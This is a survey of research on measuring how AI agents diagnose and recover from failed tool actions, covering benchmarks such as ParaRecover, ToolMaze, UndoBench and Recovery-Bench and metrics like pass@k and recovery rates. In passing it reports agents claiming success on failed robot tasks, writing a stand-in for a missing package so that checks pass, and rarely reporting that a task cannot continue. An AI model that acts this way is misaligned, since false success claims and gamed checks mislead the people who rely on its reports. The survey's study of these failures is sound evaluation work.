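# Measuring how AI agents diagnose and recover from their own failed actions

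## What it means for an agent to diagnose and recover from a failure

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools and reading what they return. The tools may be a command line, a web browser, a booking system or a robot arm. A task can take dozens of steps, and some of them go wrong, as when a command fails, a click lands in the wrong field or a payment goes out twice. Most benchmarks record only whether the agent finished the task. A smaller body of research, much of it from 2026, examines whether the agent noticed the mistake, worked out its cause and repaired the damage. How well agents do this affects how useful they are. It also affects safety, because an agent that can recover from its own failures needs less human help to finish a long task, including a harmful one.

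### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. It receives a goal, takes an action, gets back an observation, and chooses its next action in the light of everything so far. *ReAct* (2022) gave language-model agents the form of this loop that later work built on, in which the model alternates written reasoning with actions such as a Wikipedia lookup, so that each observation can change the plan. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, put the loop in symbols. Write g for the goal, and r, a and o for the reasoning, action and observation at each step. After t steps the record is

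τ = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

and the agent draws its next action from a probability distribution π(· | g, τ). The full record of a run is its trajectory. Because the draw is random, the same agent can fail a task on Monday and solve it on Tuesday with no change in what it knows. And because the failed action stays in the record, the model rereads its own mistake every time it decides what to do next, which sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't.

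The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. It also distinguishes an agent's closing message from the outcome. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

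### A failed installation, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to install a scientific package and run a short program that depends on it. The agent runs the install command, which fails with a message that no matching version exists.

The agent first has to notice that the installation failed, by reading the output instead of moving on to the program. Then it needs possible explanations, such as a misspelt package name, no connection to the package server, or a version of Python that is too new for the package. These explanations predict different results, so the agent can test them quickly by requesting a list of the package's versions from the server and checking which Python is running. If the server responds, the name is right, and every listed version requires an older Python, the agent has evidence for the third explanation. It then sets up a separate environment with the older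 Python, installs the package there and runs the program, which tests both the diagnosis and the repair.

An agent could also skip the diagnosis and repeat the command, add options at random or try another installer. This is a blind retry, and it sometimes works, for example when the server was down for a minute and the agent only needed to wait. A log that records only "failed, then succeeded" looks the same whether or not the agent diagnosed the failure.

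*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, describes recovery in much the same terms: diagnosing the failure, revising hypotheses and retrying based on evidence. It also reports a real installation in which the agent repeatedly tried to fix dependencies and build the package, and 38.5% of its environment commands ended in an error. The agent then stopped without checking that Python could import the result, and the evaluator's test failed with "No module named 'pymagsac'". Even a passing test can mislead. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) found agents that wrote a stand-in for a required package they could not obtain.

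Noticing a failure and explaining it seem to be separate abilities. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took command-line tasks that a strong model could solve and changed one thing the solution relied on, for instance by making a directory read-only. The tasks stayed solvable, but the old approach no longer worked. A language-model judge then marked how far each run got. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of runs, but GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 55.3%. The gap widened at the next stage, revising the strategy (77.5% against 47.1%). The judge was itself built on GPT-5.5, so the exact figures call for some caution, but a gap this large after near-identical recognition is hard to attribute to the judge alone.

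Other traces show that agents can react to a failure with little diagnosis. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), a study of faults in a common protocol for connecting models to tools, reports that immediately after a failed call, agents switched to another tool 57% of the time, finished the run without further calls 22% of the time and called the same tool again 21% of the time. One of the three harnesses made far more calls than the others and dominates those totals. In the traces that the researchers examined, no agent worked out whether a fault was permanent or temporary, which it would need to know to choose well between retrying and switching tools. One agent called the same failing tool twelve times in a row.

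### Kinds of error, and what counts as recovery

The failed install command is an announced error because the environment returned a visible sign of failure. A silent error is a wrong action that the environment accepts and reports as a success. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that enables roaming on the wrong phone line and gets a success message. To catch the mistake, the agent has to compare the state of the account with what the customer asked for, even though nothing prompts it to check. Agents often miss these errors. In *LEAF* (2026), a test of language-model agents that control robots, agents claimed success on 85% of their failed attempts at two tasks where the failure was hard to see.

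An agent can also receive an error message after its action has succeeded. For example, if a payment request times out after the payment has gone through, an agent that tries again pays twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that agents which retried after ambiguous failures often repeated actions that had already succeeded. Checking the external state before allowing a retry reduced this repetition.

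Evaluators can plant an error or wait for a natural one. With a planted error, they know what went wrong and where, and they can test every agent on the same fault, but the fault may look little like the mistakes agents actually make. Natural errors come from agents' own attempts, but someone has to find them in long trajectories, and a careful agent will make a different and perhaps harder set of errors than a careless one.

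Correction means undoing or repairing the effect of the error. Recovery means overcoming the error during a run, but studies disagree about what counts. Duan and colleagues count an error as recovered once the local problem is gone, whether or not the agent completes the task. Dokme and colleagues reserve "complete recovery" for runs that also finish the task, and they found that some runs passed the task's own check with the error still in place. The two criteria can give very different numbers for the same agent. On SetupBench, a set of 93 installation and configuration tasks, Bin and colleagues had a language model judge individual recovery attempts and found an average success rate of 85.5%, while the agent solved 59.1% of the tasks.

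It also matters whether the agent recovers within the same run or starts a fresh one. Within the same run, it has to deal with what the failure left behind, such as a half-installed package, a changed account or a misleading history. A fresh run usually begins from a clean environment, so the agent only has to do better the next time, without repairing any damage.

### The basic measures

The commonest measure of an agent is first-attempt success, or pass@1: the share of tasks it solves in a single run. The related measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k separate runs solves the task. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

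pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice nobody knows p, and putting a measured success rate into this formula gives an answer that is too low on average. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced the usual remedy. Run the task n times, with n at least k, and count the successes c. The estimate is then

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked from the n recorded ones are all failures. With 2 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, the simple formula gives 67% and the corrected one 78%.

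Recovery needs a different count. Duan and colleagues use the recovery proportion

R / (R + N)

where R is the number of errors from which the agent recovered and N the number from which it did not. An agent that makes ten errors and gets past six scores 60%. The unit is the error, so a run with five recovered errors and one fatal one adds five to R and still ends in failure. Nor does a high proportion establish diagnosis. Duan and colleagues label recognition separately from recovery, and in nearly a quarter of their recoveries they could find no point at which the agent visibly recognised the error.

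A run can count as a first-attempt success even if the agent had to recover from an error, because a "first attempt" is a whole run, not a single action. The agent in the installation example hit an error, diagnosed it, repaired it and finished, so its run is a success under pass@1.

Two agents can have the same pass@1 even if only one of them can recover from serious errors. Suppose agent A makes a serious error in 40% of its runs and fails all of those runs, while agent B makes one in 80% of its runs but recovers and finishes half of those runs. If both agents finish every error-free run, A's pass@1 is 60%. B's is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, which is also 60%, but two thirds of its successes come from runs in which it recovered.

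### Why success after retries does not prove diagnosis

An agent that solves a task 20% of the time and learns nothing from failure still has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Someone who watched it fail three times and then succeed might well believe that it had learned from its failures.

The 20% has to be the success rate on that task. An agent that always solves one task in five and never solves the others also has a pass@1 of 20%, but it still solves only 20% of the tasks when given five attempts at each. So retries help most on tasks that the agent can already sometimes do.

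A real experiment produced a figure close to the 67%. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026) collected 252 failed programs that a small model had written for a simulated robot arm. After the scene was reset, the model wrote new programs without being told what had gone wrong, and it solved 68.3% of the cases within five retries. Feedback on the failure raised that to 85.3%, but in a control condition, feedback taken from a different kind of failure on the same task raised it to 86.1%. The useful part was apparently general advice about the task. The experiment doesn't show that specific feedback is worthless, because it used short, standard messages and its margins of error leave room for a benefit of a few points from matching them to the failure.

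Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran a similar control on programming problems. For the smallest model, feedback from the failed test raised success from 56.6% to 68.8% over up to eight retries. But telling the model only that its program was wrong also gave 68.8%, and starting over without showing it the failed program gave 74.9%. Models shown their failed program often wrote nearly the same one again.

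These were small models, and the result does not carry over to stronger ones. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared repair from error messages with independent attempts. For the three stronger of its four models, repair did as well or better and used less text. *LEAF* compared robot agents that kept the history of their earlier attempts with agents that did not. On tasks with a single hidden cause, 20% of the paired runs succeeded only with the history and 1% only without it. This comparison is decent evidence of learning from failure. Without one like it, a success rate after retries does not show whether an agent diagnosed the failure or just kept trying.

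### From self-correction to agents

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model that failed a trial wrote a short note on what it should have done differently. The harness stored the last few notes, reset the environment and started a new trial with the notes in view. The agent solved 130 of 134 text-based household tasks over twelve rounds of learning, while plain retries stopped improving after six or seven. On a set of factual questions, plain retries solved none of those the model had first got wrong, so the gain there did not come from repeated attempts alone. These improvements were still across fresh runs, and the method did not require the agent to undo the effects of its failed actions.

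Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, objected to the source of the failure signal in several earlier experiments, including the one on factual questions in *Reflexion*. In those experiments, the model was told after each try whether its answer matched the correct one, which showed it when to try again and when to stop. Huang and colleagues removed this signal and asked models to review their own answers unaided, which they call intrinsic self-correction. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. With the signal, it had risen to 97.5%. They explain the drop by saying that the models could not reliably judge their own reasoning and so changed right answers to wrong ones. They also asked that any method using several responses be compared with a baseline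 that uses the same number, which addresses another form of the retry problem.

Outside feedback can help models correct their mistakes. In *CRITIC* (2023), Gou, Shao and colleagues let models check their answers with a search engine or by running code. One older OpenAI model's score on mathematics problems rose from 70.1% to 72.2% when it could run its code, but fell to 68.3% when it reviewed its work without the tool. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, concluded that self-correction works well where reliable external feedback is available, and that large-scale fine-tuning can also enable self-correction. No study it reviewed had shown success on general tasks when the only feedback came from a prompted model.

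An agent gets external feedback at nearly every step, so the pessimism of 2023 does not directly apply to it. Later agent studies examined whether an agent can find out why an action failed in an environment it can investigate, rather than whether a model can improve an answer by rereading it. Several of them identify diagnosis as the main difficulty. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) gave agents that had failed because of faulty tools either a hint about the problem or ten more rounds without one. GPT-5.4-Mini reached an accuracy of 84% with the hint and 52% with the extra rounds. The robot agents in *LEAF* tended to repeat the same flawed choice when they learned only that they had failed, and in one task they never removed a transparent lid. Once they learned the cause, the strongest models could carry out the repair, but weaker models struggled with that too. When Singh and colleagues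 told agents in advance what had changed in the environment, the agents regained on average 71.7% of the performance they had lost, so knowing what was wrong did not restore all of it.

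## Errors planted by the evaluator: ParaRecover, ToolMaze and UndoBench

When evaluators plant an error, they know its cause and can check the agent's diagnosis against it. Three benchmarks from 2026 plant errors in the agent's plan, in the tools it calls, or in the connection it uses to learn whether an action went through.

### Finding an error in a plan

Many tasks contain steps that can run at the same time. An agent planning a trip can search for flights and check the weather together, but it has to know the arrival date before it books a hotel. Guan, Yin and Shen (2026), in *ParaRecover*, write such a plan as a graph in which each node is a tool call and an arrow means that one call needs the result of another. If Dep(v) is the set of calls that v depends on, and s(u) is 1 when call u has finished and 0 otherwise, then

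v can run when s(u) = 1 for every u in Dep(v)

The agent works in rounds. In each round it makes all the calls that can run, reads the results and updates the graph.

Every test case starts partway through a task. The agent receives the previous round's plan and the latest tool results, which contain an error, and has to write an analysis followed by a revised plan. The errors fall into 14 types. Some concern the structure of the plan, such as running two calls in parallel when one needs the other's output. Some concern the arguments, such as a date of 32 February. The rest concern the tools and include timeouts, empty responses, calls to tools that don't exist and calls that serve no purpose. In the 4,033 easier cases, the error occurred in the round just before. In the 6,593 harder ones, errors have carried over from earlier rounds or accumulated. About a quarter of the cases (2,812 of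 10,626) contain errors that arose in real runs, and the researchers planted the errors in the rest.

The tool calls in these plans run in parallel because they serve independent parts of the task, not because they test rival explanations of a failure. To test rival explanations, an agent would list several possible causes of one failure and run checks that could distinguish them, as the agent in the installation example did. ParaRecover does not require this. One scoring item gives credit for separating the real cause from misleading ones, but an agent can earn it by reasoning about results it already has.

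The scoring has 15 items in three groups of five. The structural items check, among other things, that the new plan is a valid graph, that its tool calls are legal and that it matches the agent's written analysis. The diagnostic items ask whether the agent cited the right parts of the plan, read the tool results correctly, found the root cause instead of describing the symptom, recognised which later steps the error affects, and had enough evidence for its conclusion. The items on the next step ask whether the agent changed only what it had to, repaired the knock-on damage, kept to the original goal and added no needless steps. That group also includes a measure of efficiency:

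efficiency = S × min(1, G / T)

T is the number of rounds the agent took, G is the number in the reference solution, and S is 1 if the agent finished and 0 otherwise. In one case, a user wanted a layout for a vegetable garden, and a tool returned nothing because an argument had the wrong type. The agent blamed an earlier step and restarted the whole workflow. It took 18 rounds when 6 would have been enough, so its efficiency was 0.33, but the run still counts as a success under pass@1.

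A language model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, judges 13 of the 15 items, giving each 1, 0.5 or 0. Guan and colleagues compared its marks with human ones on 400 cases per item. The marks matched exactly 80.7% of the time and differed by 0.12 points on average, which implies that in about 5% of marks the judge gave 1 where people gave 0, or the reverse. That is good enough for comparing averages over thousands of cases, but less so for assessing a single diagnosis. Agreement may be lower on new cases, because the researchers refined the judge's instructions against the same human marks. They also don't report agreement corrected for chance. The choice of judge seems to matter little, since the average scores of five of the models moved by less than 1.5 points when GPT-4o marked them instead.

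No model averaged 70 out of 100 on the 15 items. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest, with 69.2 on the easier cases and 66.9 on the harder ones. Yet every model had a pass@1 above 89% on the easier cases. The lowest pass@1 on the harder cases was 88.8%, from GPT-4o mini, whose process score on those cases was only 36.9.

Part of this contrast comes from a lenient definition of success. A run passes if the agent reaches the final node of its plan within 40 rounds, in an environment where another language model makes up the tool results. Agents can therefore pass despite poor diagnosis and wasteful repairs, and the benchmark doesn't check whether their final answers are right. The process scores do seem meaningful, though. When Guan and colleagues trained a small model on highly scored plans, its efficiency, which is measured without a judge, rose from 36.5 to 40.9 out of 100 on the easier cases.

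The models scored better on diagnosis than on choosing the next step. GPT-5.2 had the highest diagnostic score on the easier cases, 81.8, but scored 41.2 on the next step. The size of that gap means little by itself because the two groups of items may not be equally strict. However, the gap fits the earlier evidence that an agent can identify what is wrong and still fail to repair it.

Visible errors were not always easier to diagnose. For DeepSeek-V4-flash, diagnostic scores on the easier cases were highest for errors in arguments (80 to 84) and lowest for needless tool calls (69), which usually produce no failure message. But timeouts also scored low (72), even though the agent is told when one occurs. It learns that something failed but almost nothing about why. A message about a wrong parameter type, by contrast, nearly identifies the cause.

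*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests diagnosis without asking the model to act. The researchers collected 1,821 recorded episodes from six kinds of task, including text adventures, household chores and travel planning. A model has to determine whether each episode contains a failure worth addressing, at which steps it happened, and what caused it. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, both models from 2025, correctly judged whether there was a failure around 94% of the time. But the researchers had selected episodes that contained failures, so a model that always answered yes would probably do well too. Both models got all three answers right in fewer than 30% of episodes, and they most often got the cause wrong.

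The same study offers some evidence that a correct diagnosis helps agents avoid similar mistakes later. For mistakes within a single step, agents avoided a similar mistake in 48.5% of tests when the model had got all three answers right, and in 37.3% of the other tests. Finding the right steps without the right cause brought no such benefit.

### Telling replanning from blind retry

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) plant faults in the tools. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools for things like booking travel, looking up share prices and controlling household devices. Each task runs once without a fault and once under each of four kinds of fault. An explicit fault returns an error message, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable". An implicit fault returns data in the right format with the wrong content, such as a negative number of items in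 stock. Either kind can be transient, affecting only the first call to the tool, or permanent, lasting for the rest of the run.

An agent can recover from a transient fault by simply calling the tool again. If the fault is permanent, retrying won't work, so the agent has to find another way to do the step or, if there isn't one, stop and report that it cannot complete the task. A benchmark with only transient faults therefore could not distinguish an agent that retries blindly from one that replans.

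Whether another way exists depends on the structure of the task. The simplest tasks are a single chain of about five calls with no substitutes. Others offer a substitute for one step, or require the agent to replace a whole sequence of tools with another. The most complex tasks combine several such branch points and take 11 calls on average. Zhu and colleagues list every valid route through a task in advance, so they know the shortest way to recover from each fault. If a task offers two weather services, for example, whichever one the agent calls first will fail and the other will work, so the agent cannot avoid the fault by luck.

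They measure recovery separately from success. The recovery rate is the share of runs that met the fault in which the agent dealt with it, whether or not it went on to finish the task. A second measure, recovery cost, picks up wasted effort. For a run that met the fault,

cost = 1 − S × c* / max(c, c*)

where c is the number of calls the agent made from the first faulty response to the end, c* is the smallest number that would have sufficed, and S is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. An agent that needed four calls and made eight has a cost of 0.5, and an agent that failed has a cost of 1. So an agent that stumbles on the working tool after many attempts still gets credit for recovering, but its cost is high.

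When there were no faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the tasks, more than any other model, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71.3%. The table gives their success rates under each kind of fault, first with standard instructions and then with a warning that tools may fail or return unexpected data.

| Model and instructions | Explicit, transient | Explicit, permanent | Implicit, transient | Implicit, permanent |
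|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with warning | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with warning | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost as well under explicit transient faults as with no fault, but much worse when a retry was no longer enough. The nine models showed the same pattern, with an average recovery rate with the warning of 81.4% for explicit transient faults and 38.1% for explicit permanent ones. High recovery from transient faults is therefore weak evidence that a model can replan.

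Implicit faults were harder still. With standard instructions, both models in the table failed more than 90% of the tasks. The warning asked agents to consider whether the returned data was coherent and usable, and it raised Gemini's success under implicit transient faults more than sixfold. A few lines of instructions were enough to produce this gain, so some of the failures happened because agents didn't check the data for problems they could already spot. Even with the warning, the average recovery rate was still 37 points lower for implicit faults than for explicit ones.

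Agents also rarely stopped when they should have. In the tasks with no substitutes, the correct response to a permanent fault is to report that the task cannot continue. With standard instructions, no model did this in more than 9% of those tasks after an explicit fault, although several models completed more than half of the tasks in which one step had a substitute. The instructions probably contributed, since they require the agent to complete every sub-task and don't mention stopping.

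Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to see how size affects recovery. For every tenfold increase in parameters, success without faults rose by 17.9 points and the recovery rate by only 4.9. They conclude that recovery benefits much less from scale than ordinary task completion does. Six models are weak evidence for a trend, especially since they come from several developers and differ in much more than size. All six, with standard instructions, also recovered from implicit faults so rarely that there was little variation for size to explain.

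### Recovery on tasks the agent can already do

If an agent fails a task that contains a planted fault, the fault may not be the reason. The agent might have failed anyway. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, deal with this by running every trial twice from the same starting state and random seed, once with the fault and once without. They then report recovery only for the trials in which the agent succeeded without the fault. Let C be 1 if the run without the fault succeeds and F be 1 if the run with the fault succeeds. Over N trials,

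raw recovery rate = ΣF / N

conditional recovery rate = ΣCF / ΣC

The main fault they plant is a lost acknowledgement, as in the earlier double-payment example. The service carries out the action, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. A run counts as recovered only if the final state is correct and no action has taken effect twice.

One of the 12 test workflows asks the agent to change the structure of a database and record the change in a log. Without the fault, two small open-weight models solved it in 48 of 80 runs. With the fault and a harness that retried failed calls, 25 of those 48 runs still ended correctly, so the conditional recovery rate is 52.1%. Dividing by all 80 runs would give 31%, but that would include 32 runs in which the agent couldn't do the task even without the fault. In a workflow that replaces stored files, the agents never succeeded without the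 fault, so their conditional rate is 0/0, which Sah and colleagues leave undefined. Reporting it as 0% would suggest that the agents were bad at recovering, but the trials provide no evidence about that.

Across the 12 workflows, the small models succeeded in 83.5% of runs without the fault. Their conditional recovery rate was 46.7% over three methods of handling failed calls. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did about as well without the fault (79.2%), but with the harness that simply retried, they recovered in only 21.5% of cases, compared with 42.8% for the small models.

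Conditioning makes agents harder to compare. Each agent is scored only on the tasks it can already do, so a weak agent may face an easier set than a strong one. To compare the two small models fairly, Sah and colleagues used only the ten workflows that both could do. The smaller model recovered in 54.2% of cases and the larger in 44.5%, but with so few workflows the margin of error includes zero difference. Running each workflow with 20 random seeds gives thousands of runs but doesn't make the tasks more varied.

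A more serious problem is that these rates depend heavily on the harness and the service, as well as the model. In the basic condition, the harness decides what to do after an error, and it repeats the call up to three times. Whether the repeat causes harm depends largely on the service. In a workflow that renews a customer's service agreement, the agents succeeded in all 80 runs without the fault and in none of the 80 with it, because the service treated a repeated request as a new renewal. In a workflow that labels a software release, they recovered in all 80 runs, because the service rejects a second label with the same name. When Sah and colleagues changed every service to ignore repeated requests but kept the models the same, the commercial models' conditional recovery rate reached 97.2%. The low rates are therefore good evidence that blind retries are dangerous, but little evidence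 of whether a model would investigate an ambiguous error if it could choose what to do.

The timing of the fault mattered just as much. With the same retry rule, the commercial models recovered in 78.4% of cases when the connection failed before the service had acted, but in only 21.5% when it failed afterwards. On four workflows where the fault interrupted a change halfway, blind retry never worked. A rule that checked the state of the service before retrying recovered 25.9% of these interrupted changes, all in one workflow where the check showed what was already in place and the agent could continue from there. In another workflow, a lock file left by the interrupted operation blocked the repair. The recovery rate on a benchmark that planted its faults at only one of these moments could therefore be near 80% or exactly zero, depending on the moment.

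### The case for and against planted errors

Planting errors lets an evaluator give every model the same known fault, compare each run with one in which nothing went wrong, and change one property of the fault while keeping the rest fixed. UndoBench could compare the effects of timing only because it controlled when connections dropped. Other researchers can also reuse the faults. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) ran 80 of the harder implicit-fault tasks from ToolMaze on five models, four of which the original study had not tested.

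The main objection to planted faults is that they often contain visible clues. Even the implicit faults in ToolMaze do, because the instructions for generating them required that common sense alone be enough to detect the problem. For example, a tool might report ten results and return an empty list. By contrast, when an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line, nothing in the response looks odd. The poor results on implicit faults are therefore more worrying, since the agents missed problems that the designers meant to be obvious. Even a good result on such faults would not show that an agent can catch an error that leaves no clue in the response.

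Most of these faults also come from outside the agent. When a tool returns nonsense, the agent still understands the task and can use that understanding to notice the problem. But if the agent misread the task, it will probably judge the result by the same misreading. ParaRecover contains both natural and planted errors, so it could have tested how much this matters, but Guan and colleagues do not report separate scores for the two. Their mix of errors is also artificial. Each of the 14 types makes up 5% to 10% of the easier cases, whereas in real runs a few types dominated, such as arguments of the wrong type and redundant calls.

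*DataTrace* (2026), a test of agents that trace faults in data pipelines, compared planted faults with real incidents and ranked three OpenAI models in the same order on both. The strongest, GPT-5, identified the root cause in 43% of cases with planted faults and 70% with real ones, while GPT-4o mini did so in 11% and 10%. This is only weak support for using planted faults to rank models, because two rankings of three models will match by chance one time in six, and there were only ten real incidents. The types of fault also did not overlap. The real ones were almost entirely mistakes in logic with no visible error, while the planted ones included structural faults and a mixture of visible and silent symptoms. But the two stronger models did better on the real incidents, so natural silent faults are not always harder to diagnose. A recovery rate on planted faults may help to rank agents,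 but it is a poor estimate of how often they would recover in practice.

Making planted errors more lifelike may not be enough to fix this. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on planted mistakes, including multiplication errors that closely matched the models' own, but the models still did not learn to correct their own mistakes. The study was about training and involved no tools, so it bears only indirectly on benchmarks. But it suggests that correcting a mistake someone else inserted and correcting one's own are different skills, even when the mistakes look alike.

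*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) avoids planted errors for a similar reason. It asks models to find the first mistake in real runs from software engineering, computer use and science. An evaluator who also wants to test repair can save the state just after a natural error and have every agent resume from there, as Dokme and colleagues do. This keeps much of the control that planting errors provides.

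## Recovery-Bench: taking over another agent's failed run

Recovery-Bench starts every agent from a natural failure. A weak agent attempts a task and fails, and a different agent must then finish it from the state the first one left. Letta, a company that builds agents, released the benchmark in August 2025 and announced it in *Introducing Recovery-Bench*.

### How the 2025 test worked

The tasks come from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line jobs for agents. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, each task consists of an instruction, a container (an isolated computer environment) and a test script. In one task, the agent must fit two peaks in measurements from a graphene sample.

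Recovery-Bench first ran gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on each task in a clean environment and kept only the failed runs. Five other models then took over those runs: GPT-5, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Claude 4 Sonnet from Anthropic. Recovery means completing the task, so an agent that repairs damage but doesn't finish gets no credit.

A failed run leaves behind a record of commands and terminal output, and a changed environment that may contain a broken function or a misapplied patch. The researchers always gave the next agent the environment but varied how much of the record they included.

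| Condition | Environment | Record of the failed run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean start (for comparison) | Original | None |
| Environment only | As the failed run left it | None |
| Environment and summary | As the failed run left it | A summary of the actions |
| Environment and history | As the failed run left it | The full history of actions |

The changed environment alone made the models do significantly worse. Adding a summary of what had happened lowered their scores further, and the full history lowered them the most. Letta calls what a failed run leaves behind "context pollution", which includes both misleading records and damaged files.

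### A different ranking

The five models solved an average of 26.3% of the tasks from a clean start and 11.2% in recovery, a relative drop of 57%. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best clean-start score (34.8%) but came third in recovery, while GPT-5 came first in recovery after solving only 20.2% from a clean start. Among the weaker models, o4-mini had the lowest clean-start score but did much better than GPT-4.1 in recovery.

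*Recovery-Bench* (2025), a workshop paper by Tan, Lin, Sen and Zaharia, concludes that resilience to context pollution is a distinct measure of an agent's performance. Letta goes further and calls recovery an "orthogonal capability", uncorrelated with problem-solving strength. The change in ranking is good evidence that recovery is a distinct measure, since the model with the best clean-start score was not the best at recovery, but five models are too few to establish that the two abilities are uncorrelated.

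Later work also suggests that the two abilities overlap. *ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open-weight model on command-line tasks. With ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, it solved 28.0% of a newer version of Terminal-Bench. When it also practised continuing from its own failed runs, it solved 34.8%. Both figures are for runs with a clean start, so practice at recovery improved ordinary performance. The reason may be that many first attempts contain errors from which the agent has to recover.

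A model can still make more mistakes than another and compensate by fixing them. In *LEAF*, the test of robot agents, GPT-6 Astra kept hold of the object on only 40% of its first grasps. But it matched a Claude Opus model over the first attempt as a whole, because it fixed its own mistakes twice as often.

### Newer results

The 2025 scores are out of date. By mid-2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 83.4% on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard. According to its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page, Vals AI no longer runs that version on new models because performance on it has saturated. The tasks have changed between versions, so these figures don't measure progress exactly, but clean-start performance has clearly improved greatly.

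There is less evidence about recovery. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran three GPT-5.6 models from 12 of the benchmark's failed states. They tried three actions (retrying, verifying the current result and replacing the agent) and repeated each combination of state, model and action eight times, for 864 runs. Only 47 runs, or 5.4%, earned any reward from the task's test.

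That is less than half the 2025 average, despite much stronger models, mainly because the model often failed to follow the experiment's protocol rather than because it recovered poorly. This happened in 487 runs, most of which never reached the test. Across all runs, 364 reached the test and 46 of those succeeded (12.6%). Even this figure is not comparable with the 11.2% from 2025, because there were few failed states and the three actions were not part of the original design. So it remains unclear how much better current models would do on the original benchmark.

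Xu and colleagues also show why a ranking needs success rates beside it. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. The pattern of which one wins, over any number of trials, is the same as for probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. In general,

(p₁, p₂) and (1 − p₂, 1 − p₁)

produce the same pattern of wins and ties. The reason is that the winner depends only on the difference between the two results, and replacing p₁ with 1 − p₂ and p₂ with 1 − p₁ leaves that difference unchanged. GPT-5's first place in 2025 is therefore compatible with failing most of the tasks, as the low average suggests it did.

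### A damaged environment, a cluttered record or a poor diagnosis

An agent can fail in Recovery-Bench because the earlier run damaged the environment, because the record of that run distracts or misleads it, or because it cannot work out what went wrong. Comparing the clean start with the environment-only condition comes closest to isolating the effect of the damage, because the agent sees no record in either.

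The recovery tasks are those that gpt-4o-mini failed, so they may be harder than average. If the clean-start average covers all the tasks, this selection explains some of the drop from 26.3% to 11.2%, but probably not much. For selection to explain all of it, gpt-4o-mini would have had to solve about 17% of the tasks, even if the other models had solved every task it solved. A score of 17% would be implausibly close to GPT-5's 20.2%.

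Taking over a run can also lower success when the earlier agent has not failed. *ContinuityBench* (2026) interrupted runs by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash partway through and had agents resume from the same environment. Average success fell from 41.7% without an interruption to 28.0% with one. Recovery-Bench does not include handovers from runs that were going well, so some of the apparent difficulty with errors may be difficulty with unfinished work. *ContinuityBench* also only weakly supports the finding that a full history is worse than a summary. A summary alone beat a summary with the full history in 11 of 18 settings, but if the two were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the summary alone would occur about a quarter of the time.

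Recovery-Bench's comparisons between records keep the environment fixed, so they show that the record did harm on balance. But a longer record also gives the agent more text to read, which could itself do harm. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of length from that of the failures. They paused runs of text-based household tasks, inserted failed actions that had changed nothing, and let the agent continue with the same number of moves left. As a control, they inserted neutral exchanges of the same length. Three failures lowered success by 8.2 to 8.8 percentage points, and three neutral exchanges lowered it by 5.6 to 5.9. About two thirds of the drop therefore came from the extra text alone.

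Uncontrolled comparisons can greatly exaggerate this effect. In ordinary runs on the same tasks, Wang and colleagues found that a small model succeeded 40.1% of the time when its record contained no failed actions and 6.7% of the time when failed actions made up at least 40% of the record. Task difficulty probably accounts for much of that gap, since harder tasks lead to both more failed actions and lower success rates.

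However, a harness can also cause problems by deleting failures. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) found that removing a failed exchange made Llama models stop working on the task far too often. Keeping the exchange and adding a new message avoided this.

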